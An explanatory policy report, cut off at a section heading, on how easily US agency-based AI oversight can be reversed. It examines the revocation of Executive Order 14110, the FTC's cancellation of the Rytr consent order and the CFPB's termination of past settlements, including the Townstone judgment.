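# How durable is AI oversight built on agency enforcement rather than statute?

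## What is agency oversight of AI, and what legal tools does it use?

Agency oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of AI companies and products by government agencies, using powers they already hold. It is the main form of federal AI oversight in the United States because Congress has never passed a general AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, brings cases against companies that mislead people about AI or use it to deceive them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices containing AI may be sold. Other agencies apply lending, housing and employment law to firms that use software to choose borrowers, tenants or staff. Presidents have also issued orders about AI and negotiated agreements with the companies that build it. A new president or agency head can change much of this without Congress,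 so its durability is in doubt each time power changes hands.

### Why oversight grew from agencies

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. None of these laws created broad powers to regulate AI or banned any use of it. The most expansive, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, created a coordinating office and advisory bodies and directed research funding.

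Little had changed by late 2026. That September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' (2026) *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats did well in the November midterms, but any bill they pass must still survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

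Agencies could act in the meantime because many older laws apply regardless of the technology used. A lender that turns down an applicant has to give reasons, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. In April 2023, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, officials from four agencies, wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. They also listed what their agencies had already done. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that a model's complexity is no defense for breaking credit law. The Justice Department had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant screening by algorithm. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had explained how disability law applies to hiring software, and the FTC had made firms destroy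 algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

The FTC oversees AI mainly through Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in general terms. In September 2024, the agency announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Davis Polk's *FTC announces new enforcement initiative targeting deceptive AI practices* quotes then-chair Lina Khan as saying "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books."

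Product safety law was even easier to apply to AI. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). When the list had 1,247 entries, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% had come through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That route suits AI that does a familiar job. The FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI. No older federal statute plainly requires developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most advanced capabilities of their time, to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Presidents have tried to fill that gap with orders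 and agreements.

### The tools and how each one ends

The table shows the usual way to undo each tool. The speeds are rough and exclude litigation. Courts can also strike down any unlawful measure, and Congress can override most agency and presidential action by passing a law.

| Tool | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Procedure | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote over a veto | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | A later law or a court ruling | Usually years |
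| Legislative rule (a binding regulation) | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | The agency; Congress, for recent rules | Public notice and comment; a joint resolution in Congress | A year or more for the agency, months for Congress |
| Consent order (a settlement that the agency itself issues) | The agency and the company | The agency | The agency reopens the order, at the company's request or on its own initiative, and votes | Weeks to months |
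| Consent decree (a settlement that a court enters as its judgment) | A court, at the request of the agency and the company | The court | A motion to vacate or modify, which a judge must grant | Months or longer |
| Guidance (an agency's statement of how it reads or will apply the law) | An agency | The agency | A withdrawal notice, usually without public comment | A day |
| Executive order | The president | The same president or any later one | A new order | A day |
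| Voluntary agreement | Government and companies | Either side | Withdrawal, or simply ceasing to comply | At once |

Agencies usually use several of these tools together, and a weak one often depends on a strong one. The four agencies' joint statement, for example, is guidance, and it ends with a note that it creates no new rights or obligations and is not enforceable. An agency could withdraw it quickly. The credit and housing statutes it describes would not change, though a lender might reasonably guess that the agency had lost interest in applying them to algorithms.

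An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. To put duties on private companies, the president needs a power from a statute or the Constitution. Voluntary agreements need no such power, which is one reason presidents like them. On September 29, 2026, top AI executives signed an accord on frontier-model safety with President Trump, as Lau and colleagues reported. Binding bills stalled in the Senate that same month.

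### What durability means

A measure can outlast a change of leadership in three senses. It can stay *in force*, keeping whatever legal effect it had. It can still be *enforced*, meaning that an agency, a court or someone else with authority pursues violations. And it can still be *acted on*, meaning that the companies or other bodies it addresses follow it.

A legal requirement can stay in force while agencies only partly carry it out. A 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act, requires nearly every federal agency to keep an inventory of its own uses of AI. It stayed in force when the presidency changed hands in January 2025, by which time agencies had reported more than 1,990 current and planned uses. But in December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for fully carrying out federal AI requirements. The Congressional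 Research Service found 31 of them still open in May 2025. Agencies may have made partial progress on the open recommendations, and this law binds agencies rather than companies.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. Most concerned the government's own conduct, but Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are, roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could also be used for dangerous purposes. The companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behavior. Owners of very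 large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty for models applied to any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Biden relied chiefly on the Defense Production Act for the authority to demand all this. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes the act as a Korean War-era law.

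President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as item 59 of 78. The revocation ended the reporting duties for developers and cluster owners. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a president could invoke it again for the same purpose, but the act requires these reports only if an administration asks for them. Had the Commerce Department first put the duty into a final legislative rule, repealing it would normally have required public notice and comment.

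The order was revoked in a single day, and not because agencies had neglected it. By the end of 2024, they had reportedly met all but a few of its deadlines, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance, "or propose" doing so. The words "or propose" cover measures that an agency cannot lawfully drop immediately. Trump told agencies to grant every available exemption from those measures until they could complete the change, which leaves a measure in force but requires hardly anyone to follow it.

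The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Both had remained in effect after the revocation. The office issued new policy in April 2025. It had to have some policy because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue a memorandum on the subject, but Congress left most of the content to the administration in office.

Two other Biden orders touching on AI, both from January 2025, survived at first because Trump had not put them on his list of orders to revoke. The one on cybersecurity stayed unchanged until June, when Trump amended it with an order published in the Federal Register (2025). He cut a project to test AI in defending the energy sector and an instruction to prioritize research on designing secure AI systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

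Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan is not law, and *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes its contents as nonbinding policy goals. The plan's text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that agencies identify and revise or repeal rules, guidance and administrative orders that needlessly hinder AI. It also recommends reviewing every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, along with all FTC final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seeking to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation."

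That recommendation was needed because the FTC had obtained its settlements under the FTC Act and other statutes, not Executive Order 14110, so revoking the executive order left them in place. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) reported that more than a dozen orders, decrees and injunctions were under review. The FTC later set aside its consent order against the AI writing service Rytr.

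In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked.

### Three views of what lasts

Each administration has rescinded or rewritten its predecessor's AI orders, and agencies have dropped work as a result. Some people conclude that only a statute lasts. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of broad federal regulation also argue that a law would give developers more certainty and the public more reason to trust AI. Getting such a law through Congress would be difficult.

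Others see the ease of changing agency policy as its main advantage. Opponents of new regulation argue that agencies can handle many AI risks under existing laws, and that nobody can write good detailed rules for a technology that changes this fast. The reporting threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is a fair example. In October 2023 it was reportedly above every model in use, and by May 2025 xAI's Grok-3 had passed it. Biden had let the Commerce Secretary update the threshold, whereas Congress would have had to amend a number fixed in statute. Support for using existing powers extends beyond opponents of new regulation. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes wide agreement that policymakers should use existing laws where they can, especially while Congress does nothing, though it concedes that what this means in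 practice "remains murky."

A third position is that legal form matters less than whether anyone has the staff, money and will to enforce the rules. Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser to the FTC, makes part of this case in AI Now Institute's *AI Could Disrupt the Election*, arguing that many agencies need more funding to take on AI and that court challenges threaten their reach. One such challenge, *Loper Bright*, led the Supreme Court in 2024 to end Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If West is right, a voluntary promise that companies are afraid to break may achieve more than a statute that agencies lack the money to enforce. A company that breaks a public promise to its customers can face a deception case under Section 5. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised clients to think carefully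 before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

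## How did the FTC undo an AI consent order?

On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled its final settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The settlement had banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any tool for writing customer reviews. Both commissioners who voted were in favor of cancelling it, Rytr consented, and no judge took part. A consent order is far stronger on paper than guidance or a voluntary pledge, but this one lasted a year and six days.

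### The complaint and the ban

The FTC brought five cases in Operation AI Comply in September 2024. According to its announcement, the commissioners approved the case against Rytr 3-2 and the other four 5-0. Three of those four were against online storefront schemes that promised easy income with the help of AI, and the fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer."

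The FTC's *Complaint* described Rytr as a service with 43 kinds of output, from emails to story plots. In April 2021 it began offering "Testimonial & Review." A user chose a tone, such as "critical" or "funny," typed a few words, and received up to three reviews. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," and the software returned a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of those details, and the FTC argued that such a review would almost certainly be false for whoever posted it.

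The agency also had usage figures from Rytr's records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another had made more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month. But the FTC did not identify any review that anyone had posted, and much of the later argument depended on that lack of evidence.

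The complaint had two counts, both under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that holds a business responsible for giving others the tools to deceive. It also charged Rytr with an unfair practice, which the Act defines as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

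Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred it from advertising or selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr also had to keep records and file a sworn compliance report after a year. The order included no fine. Rytr had already stopped offering the feature by the time the FTC announced the case, so the ban mainly limited what the company could sell in future.

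The Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) gave the public until November 4 to respond. Eight commenters did, and they were evenly split. Consumer Reports (2024) wrote that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that facilitate them, face too few consequences. Truth in Advertising (2024), a nonprofit that monitors marketing, stressed that users could fabricate a review without entering anything about their own experience. But SIIA, a software industry association, warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) of a chilling effect on the entire AI industry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also objected.

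On December 16, 2024, the FTC made the order final by another 3-2 vote. Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, the two Republican commissioners, dissented as they had in September. Donald Trump took office five weeks later and made Ferguson chairman.

### How the FTC reopened the order

Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission alter or cancel its own orders if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests on the public interest. The commission cited no new facts about Rytr, no new statute and no new court ruling on Section 5.

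The public interest ground for reopening an order is broad. The FTC cited a 1929 Supreme Court decision for its "broad discretion" to decide what is in the public interest, and a 1967 appeals court decision for the rule that reopening an order requires no stronger showing than issuing it. A new majority that disagrees with an earlier one can therefore reopen its order under the same standard used to issue it.

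FTC Rule 3.72(b) sets out the steps. The commission first serves the company with an order to show cause, a notice stating the proposed changes and the reasons for them. The company has 30 days to answer. If it does not object, or if its objection raises no factual dispute, the commission may decide from the written filings. Otherwise, the company can insist on the hearing provided for in Section 5(b) before the commission votes.

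These steps protect a company from having its order made harsher. Rytr didn't need them, since the FTC was offering to release it from its order. The company told the commission that it consented and waived its rights under the rule. That removed the notice and the 30-day wait, leaving only a public-interest finding and a vote. The public had been able to comment before the order became final, but nothing in the steps the FTC described gives outsiders a say before it cancels one.

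The FTC seems to have started the process itself. The law firm Mintz (2026) called it uncommon for the agency to set aside a consent order without a petition from the company. The FTC announced that the vote was 2-0. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only members of the five-seat commission because President Trump had fired the Democrats.

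Hardly anyone outside the FTC could challenge the decision. The FTC Act lets a company appeal an order that restricts it, but Rytr wanted this one cancelled. Consumers and competitors have no right to sue under the act. A consumer group or rival business could have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, but it would have had to show that losing the ban caused it a concrete injury. The most likely plaintiff would be an honest business that was losing customers to fake reviews. It would have had to connect those reviews to Rytr, which the FTC had not managed to do with access to the company's records. Courts also seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Cancelling a final order is a more formal act than never bringing a case, so an outsider could have argued that a court should review it, but the argument would probably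 have been weak.

### The legal reasoning for the reversal

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the shoppers did not. The Court held the company responsible because it had given the retailers the means to commit the fraud.

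In the 2025 order, the FTC listed three situations in which the theory can apply and found that Rytr's conduct matched none of them:

- **Deceptive marketing material.** A supplier gives sellers misleading material that they pass on to consumers. The FTC found no allegation that Rytr had created any.
- **An inherently deceptive product.** Courts once upheld FTC orders against makers of punch boards, which retailers used to run illegal lotteries. The FTC answered that an honest customer could use Rytr's tool to write a first draft.
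- **Knowledge.** A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law. In one case from 1963, a clockmaker let another firm use its trademark and did nothing when it learned that the firm was misleading buyers.

The knowledge requirement was the closest question. The FTC acknowledged that the huge volumes of reviews came nearest to meeting it, but the 2024 commission had never alleged that Rytr knew what its subscribers did with the reviews.

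Ferguson had argued in 2024 that without a knowledge requirement, the theory would also cover the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court refused to hold the Betamax's maker liable for users' copyright infringement because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses.

The FTC's reasoning on unfairness came mostly from *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). Holyoak argued that the majority had assumed subscribers posted drafts without correcting them, and had no evidence that they posted any at all. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. She suggested that a dog owner who reads a draft about reduced shedding might remember that the dog has been shedding more, and then write a better, more critical review. That could happen, but it is much more plausible for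 someone writing one review than for the subscriber who generated 83,000. In 2025 the FTC agreed with her main points, finding that the complaint showed no likely injury and no reason to dismiss the benefits.

### The original majority's case

The 2024 majority's best argument was that Rytr's tool supplied the false experience itself, which a pencil or a word processor does not do. The tool could write a detailed, first-person account after a user had typed only the name of a product, whereas someone who asks software to tidy up an account of a real purchase has supplied the facts.

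The volumes support that view, since nobody has honest opinions about tens of thousands of moving services. Even Holyoak conceded in a footnote that the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used." The unfairness test also covers practices that are likely to cause injury, so the FTC did not strictly have to wait for a victim. The agency had alleged that consumers find these reviews difficult or impossible to tell from real ones. If so, investigators would have trouble finding them too, and the lack of a posted example would be weaker evidence of innocence than the dissenters suggested.

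The majority also insisted that the case was narrow. In replies to its critics, the FTC (2024) wrote that it had not concluded that "any company simply offering review generation services" was breaking the law. It also turned down requests from supporters who wanted it to do more. One group had asked it to make Rytr restrict prompts written for bulk review generation, and another wanted impact assessments and records about training data.

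The ban covered every service dedicated to writing reviews, even one that asked customers detailed questions and used only their answers. Holyoak thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law.

Part of the disagreement was factual, and a trial might have resolved it. The majority alleged that the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported bringing the case if this were true, but he had seen no evidence for it. Because Rytr settled, nobody had to produce any. Holyoak objected to this use of settlements in general. She argued that the FTC can advance a theory that a court would probably reject, and other companies will still change their behavior for fear of being next.

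The 2025 order is also weak on this question. In it, the FTC wrote that the original complaint had acknowledged honest uses of the tool, including making an editable first draft. But the paragraph the FTC cited mentions only that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. Elsewhere in the complaint, the earlier commission had alleged nearly the opposite of what the 2025 order attributes to it.

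### Weak law or a change of policy?

There is good evidence that the reversal corrected a weak case. The dissenters set out their legal objections four months before Trump took office and ten months before his AI Action Plan, and they voted for the other four AI Comply cases. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) also wrote that those four cases fit squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition, and treated Rytr as the departure. Kelley Drye, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position*, wrote that the new element was holding a company directly liable for potential misuse by others. It noted that the FTC would normally pair a means-and-instrumentalities count with a charge of underlying deception. Both firms advise businesses, so they could be expected to be somewhat skeptical of a broad theory of liability. Still, no court had endorsed the FTC's use of the theory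 against a tool like this.

The evidence for a change of policy is equally clear. The 2025 order opens by citing Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that the FTC review its orders, but the FTC wrote that the plan "requires" it to. Ferguson had held the same legal view since September 2024 and had led the agency since January 2025, yet the commission acted only after the White House asked for a review. He had also written in his dissent that it was too early for the agency to move aggressively into AI regulation and that he wanted to give the industry room to develop, which had little to do with the elements of Section 5.

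Both the legal objection and the plan led the FTC to undo the order. The objection came first and was sincere, and the plan gave the agency an occasion to act on it. The FTC also connected the two in its reasoning, saying the order burdened innovation *unduly* because Rytr had not broken the law. On that logic, an order that rests on a clear violation is safe however much it burdens the company, which is some comfort to people who want the other AI orders to last. But the commission in office decides whether there was a violation, and in Rytr the FTC reversed its decision a year later on the same facts.

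### Deception cases continued

The FTC continued to bring AI cases. When it set aside the Rytr order, it promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead people about what their AI can do. It cited its order against DoNotPay as an example. The commission had issued that order on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration, and Ferguson had supported the case from the start. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional.

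In the same week as the reversal, the FTC warned companies about possible violations of its 2024 rule on consumer reviews, according to a roundup on the legal site Mondaq. The rule bans fake reviews, including those written with AI, so a business that posts them is still breaking federal law. The FTC gave up its claim against the company that sold the writing tool, at least where it cannot show that the company knew or should have known of the abuse.

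In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized its orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening." This was a conventional charge that the companies had made false claims about their own product.

Larger companies came under scrutiny that October. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the agency had opened a consumer protection investigation after a series of AI safety incidents. The FTC requested marketing materials and internal documents in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency wanted to know whether the companies' public claims were true, though an investigation may end without any charge.

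### How many AI orders are there?

One reversal is hard to interpret without knowing how many orders could have been reversed. There is no official list, and the total depends on how central AI has to be to a case for it to count. The table covers the best-known cases since 2021, and its fourth column shows whether the FTC could lift the order alone or would need a judge.

| Case | Announced | Main theory | Who can lift the order | Known reversal |
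|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | January 2021 | Deception about facial recognition and photo deletion | FTC | None reported |
| WW/Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children | March 2022 | Breach of children's privacy law | Court | None reported |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | December 2023 | Unfairness: facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | Court | None reported |
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | Deception about a "robot lawyer" | FTC | None reported; the FTC cited it with approval in 2025 |
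| Rytr | September 2024 | Means and instrumentalities; unfairness | FTC | Set aside in December 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine | September 2024 | Deception about earnings from AI-powered storefronts | Court | None reported |
| Evolv, a maker of security scanners | November 2024 | Deception about detecting weapons | Court | None reported |
| IntelliVision, a facial recognition firm | December 2024 | Deception about accuracy and bias | FTC | None reported |
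| accessiBe, a web accessibility firm | January 2025 | Deception about what its AI tool could fix | FTC | None reported |
| Cox Media Group and two others | Made final in August 2026 | Deception about an AI marketing service | FTC | None reported |

When it announced Operation AI Comply, the FTC also named four smaller AI-related cases, against Automators, Career Step, NGL Labs and CRI Genetics. These bring the total to 16 cases, 15 of which predate the change of administration. That fits Bloomberg Law's figure of more than a dozen under review.

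The Rytr order was the first to be set aside under the AI Action Plan, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. No second AI reversal appears to have followed in 2026, though the press could easily have missed a quiet modification. Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* had predicted a sustained effort to undo the previous administration's work on AI and warned that "little should be considered safe." By its count, the FTC had already reopened more orders in 2025, across all subjects, than in any earlier year.

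The most useful comparison is with five orders rather than 15, because the FTC could cancel only five of the older orders in the table without a judge. Those are the orders against Everalbum, DoNotPay, Rytr, IntelliVision and accessiBe, and the FTC has cancelled one of them.

### What predicts survival?

The severity of a remedy looks like a poor guide to whether an order will be undone. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built from its users' photos, which is arguably harsher than Rytr losing one writing feature out of 43. A Republican-led commission approved the Everalbum settlement unanimously, and nobody has reported an attempt to undo it. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, and nobody has reported a reversal of that order either, though it came from a court and so was harder to undo.

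Legal theory better explains why the FTC set aside Rytr's order and not the other four. Those four all rest on the charge that a company misled people about its own product or practices, while Rytr's rested on what customers might do with a tool. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* similarly concludes that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before it brings an unfairness case. If that is right, future orders based on unfairness, and any safety rules built on them, are more vulnerable than those based on deception. Many of the harms people fear from AI involve misuse by a customer, without any false advertising by the developer.

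The vote split fits the outcomes within Operation AI Comply just as well, since the commission later abandoned only the case that had divided it. A dissent is an unusually direct forecast of what the other party's commissioners would do with a majority, but it is available only when both parties have members on the commission. The commission that approved the Rite Aid settlement had no Republicans, so its unanimous vote doesn't indicate what a Republican majority would think.

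The dissenters voted no largely because of the legal theory, so this evidence cannot separate the effect of the theory from the effect of the vote. The pattern rests on five orders and one reversal, and it would break if the FTC cancelled a single deception order that had passed unanimously.

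## Does a settlement last longer when a judge has signed it?

Nobody has reported the FTC asking a court to lift one of its AI judgments, so we can't tell from the AI cases how much protection a judge's signature adds. The best evidence comes from consumer finance. In 2025 and 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders, set out to end many of its past settlements. It could cancel most of them alone because it had issued them itself. For the rest it needed a judge's approval, as did the Justice Department when it tried to end similar settlements. Judges often agreed, but they refused all three requests that outside groups are known to have opposed.

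The CFPB's experience is relevant to the FTC because both agencies enforce a ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and both settle some cases by their own order and others in court. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) governs requests to reopen a federal judgment, whether it concerns mortgages or facial recognition. But the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, said in 2025 that he planned to close the agency, according to NewsNation's *Trump's CFPB scraps nearly 2 dozen orders on redlining, illegal fees*. The CFPB's record is therefore better evidence of how easily an agency can drop an order than of how often the FTC will.

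### Orders the CFPB could end alone

The CFPB can cancel an order more easily than the FTC could in Rytr. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets it end its own orders "at any time", with whatever notice it thinks proper, unless the order is already before an appeals court. The CFPB has a single director, so no vote is needed. The same section largely bars courts from reviewing these orders outside a company's own appeal, which would make a challenge by consumers very difficult.

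The CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback* counts 22 orders that the agency terminated, modified or stopped enforcing between January 31 and December 31, 2025. The most recent detailed list is *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a memo by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, which oppose the cancellations. As of July 13, 2026, it counted at least 23 canceled settlements, plus one that a judge refused to let the CFPB cancel. Of these 24 settlements, 18 appear to be the agency's own orders and six are court judgments.

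The clearest losses to consumers came from two of the agency's own orders:

- **Toyota Motor Credit.** In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Toyota's lending arm to pay a $12 million penalty and return $48 million to customers, over add-on products that it had made hard to cancel. The agency ended the order on May 12, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Lets Toyota Escape Over $40 Million in Customer Refunds* (2025) reported that this cancelled about $42 million of the refunds.
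- **Navy Federal Credit Union.** The CFPB ended a November 2024 order about overdraft fees after less than eight months. The credit union no longer had to repay at least $80,689,100, according to Orrick's *CFPB cancels consent order with a federal credit union* (2025). Navy Federal said it had always complied with the law.

Neither termination order gives a reason. The Navy Federal order, CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), is two pages long. It cites the agency's statutory power and waives any past failure to comply. In a third case, the CFPB cut the penalty for the money transfer company Wise from over $2 million to $44,955.

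In at least eight other cases, the companies had already paid, so the public mostly lost some supervision when the orders ended early. Banking Dive reported that Apple had paid its $25 million penalty when the CFPB released it from its order more than four years early. U.S. Bank had paid the penalties and the compensation to harmed customers required under two separate orders. The CFPB gave similar grounds for releasing Citibank, TransUnion, Planet Home Lending and Washington Federal, which also had two orders. The groups' memo does not list how much, if anything, the companies still owed under the remaining seven orders.

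An order can still be useful after a company has paid. The CFPB fined the online lender Enova in 2023 partly for breaking a 2019 order, and in 2024 it penalized the mortgage servicer Fay for breaking one from 2017. If the agency releases a company from its order early, it loses that extra ground for punishing a repeat offense.

In its 2025 review, the CFPB said its general policy was to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, on servicemembers and veterans, and on cases clearly within its authority. It also wanted to avoid novel legal theories and work that other federal or state agencies were already doing. These are ordinary reasons for choosing new cases, but they are much less convincing as reasons to cancel Toyota's refunds, because an order to repay customers a stated sum already involves identifiable victims and a measured loss.

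### The Townstone judgment

Townstone Financial was a small Chicago mortgage company that advertised through its radio show and podcast. In July 2020, during President Trump's first term, the CFPB sued it for discouraging Black people from applying for loans. In one broadcast, the hosts called Chicago's mostly Black South Side a "war zone," according to *Judge won't allow CFPB to vacate settlement in 'unjust' Townstone case* (Yeatman, 2025), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the company.

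Judge Franklin Valderrama dismissed the case in 2023 because he read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as protecting people who apply for credit, not people who might apply. An appeals court reversed him in July 2024, and the two sides settled. On November 7, two days after the presidential election, Valderrama entered their settlement as a judgment. Townstone had to pay a $105,000 penalty, obey the act and follow compliance measures for five years. Neither court had decided whether the First Amendment protected the broadcasts.

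On March 26, 2025, the CFPB and Townstone jointly asked Judge Valderrama to vacate the judgment so that the agency could return the money. They relied on Rule 60(b)(6), which allows a court to reopen a judgment for "any other reason that justifies relief" besides the specific grounds listed earlier in the rule, such as fraud or new evidence. Courts normally require extraordinary circumstances before they use it.

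Both parties were on the same side, so neither would defend the judgment. Fourteen nonprofits defended it as *amici curiae*, outsiders whom a judge allows to submit arguments. In their brief, summarized in Public Citizen's *CFPB v. Townstone Financial*, they warned that similar requests would follow every change of president.

The case for vacating was stronger than that warning suggests, because an agency that finds it has punished a company for its opinions has good reason to want to return the money. The case relied on a declaration by Dan Bishop, a White House budget office adviser working part-time at the CFPB, who had reviewed the agency's files. According to CFPB and Townstone Financial's *Parties' Joint Brief Responding to Coalition Amicus Brief Opposing Motion to Vacate* (2025), the files showed that the lawsuit depended on six statements that took up 16 minutes of 78 hours of programming,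 and that no consumer had complained. They also showed that staff had saved the owner's tweets, including one opposing looting, and had written that the case would allow further investigation of Townstone's "views on race and racism."

The brief also argued that vacating the judgment would hurt nobody. The settlement had resolved no legal question and sent no money to consumers. Townstone had closed by the end of 2024 and had no obligations left. Courts are wary of undoing a decree when many people depend on it, but this one affected only the company and the agency.

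On June 12, 2025, Judge Valderrama refused to vacate the judgment. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order* (2025), he accepted that courts have sometimes relaxed the standard when both sides want a judgment vacated. He declined to relax it here because Townstone's alleged conduct had affected the public, which made this more than a private dispute. Applying the full standard, he gave most weight to both sides having settled voluntarily. He was not persuaded by the CFPB's claim that it had discovered the case was baseless, noting that the agency had investigated and sued under the same president. He agreed that an agency must not target people for protected speech, but no court had ruled that the CFPB had done so.

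He also worried that if he granted the motion, new leaders could try to undo any settlement they thought unwise or badly motivated, which he called "a Pandora's box the Court refuses to open." A week earlier, the Supreme Court had insisted on a strict reading of Rule 60(b)(6) in *BLOM Bank v. Honickman*.

The ruling makes a stronger case for finality than for fairness to Townstone. Valderrama never decided whether Bishop's account was true, and if it was, the company paid to settle a case that should never have been brought. But Bishop worked for the leadership that wanted the judgment set aside, and Townstone stood to gain by agreeing with him, so neither party was going to test his evidence. Steve Simpson, one of the company's lawyers, complained that the court "seemed fixated on the actions of two Trump administrations" and had lost sight of an agency bent on punishing speech. He said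 his side was evaluating its options. The CFPB's page on the case, *Townstone Financial, Inc. and Barry Sturner*, lists no appeal.

### When judges said yes

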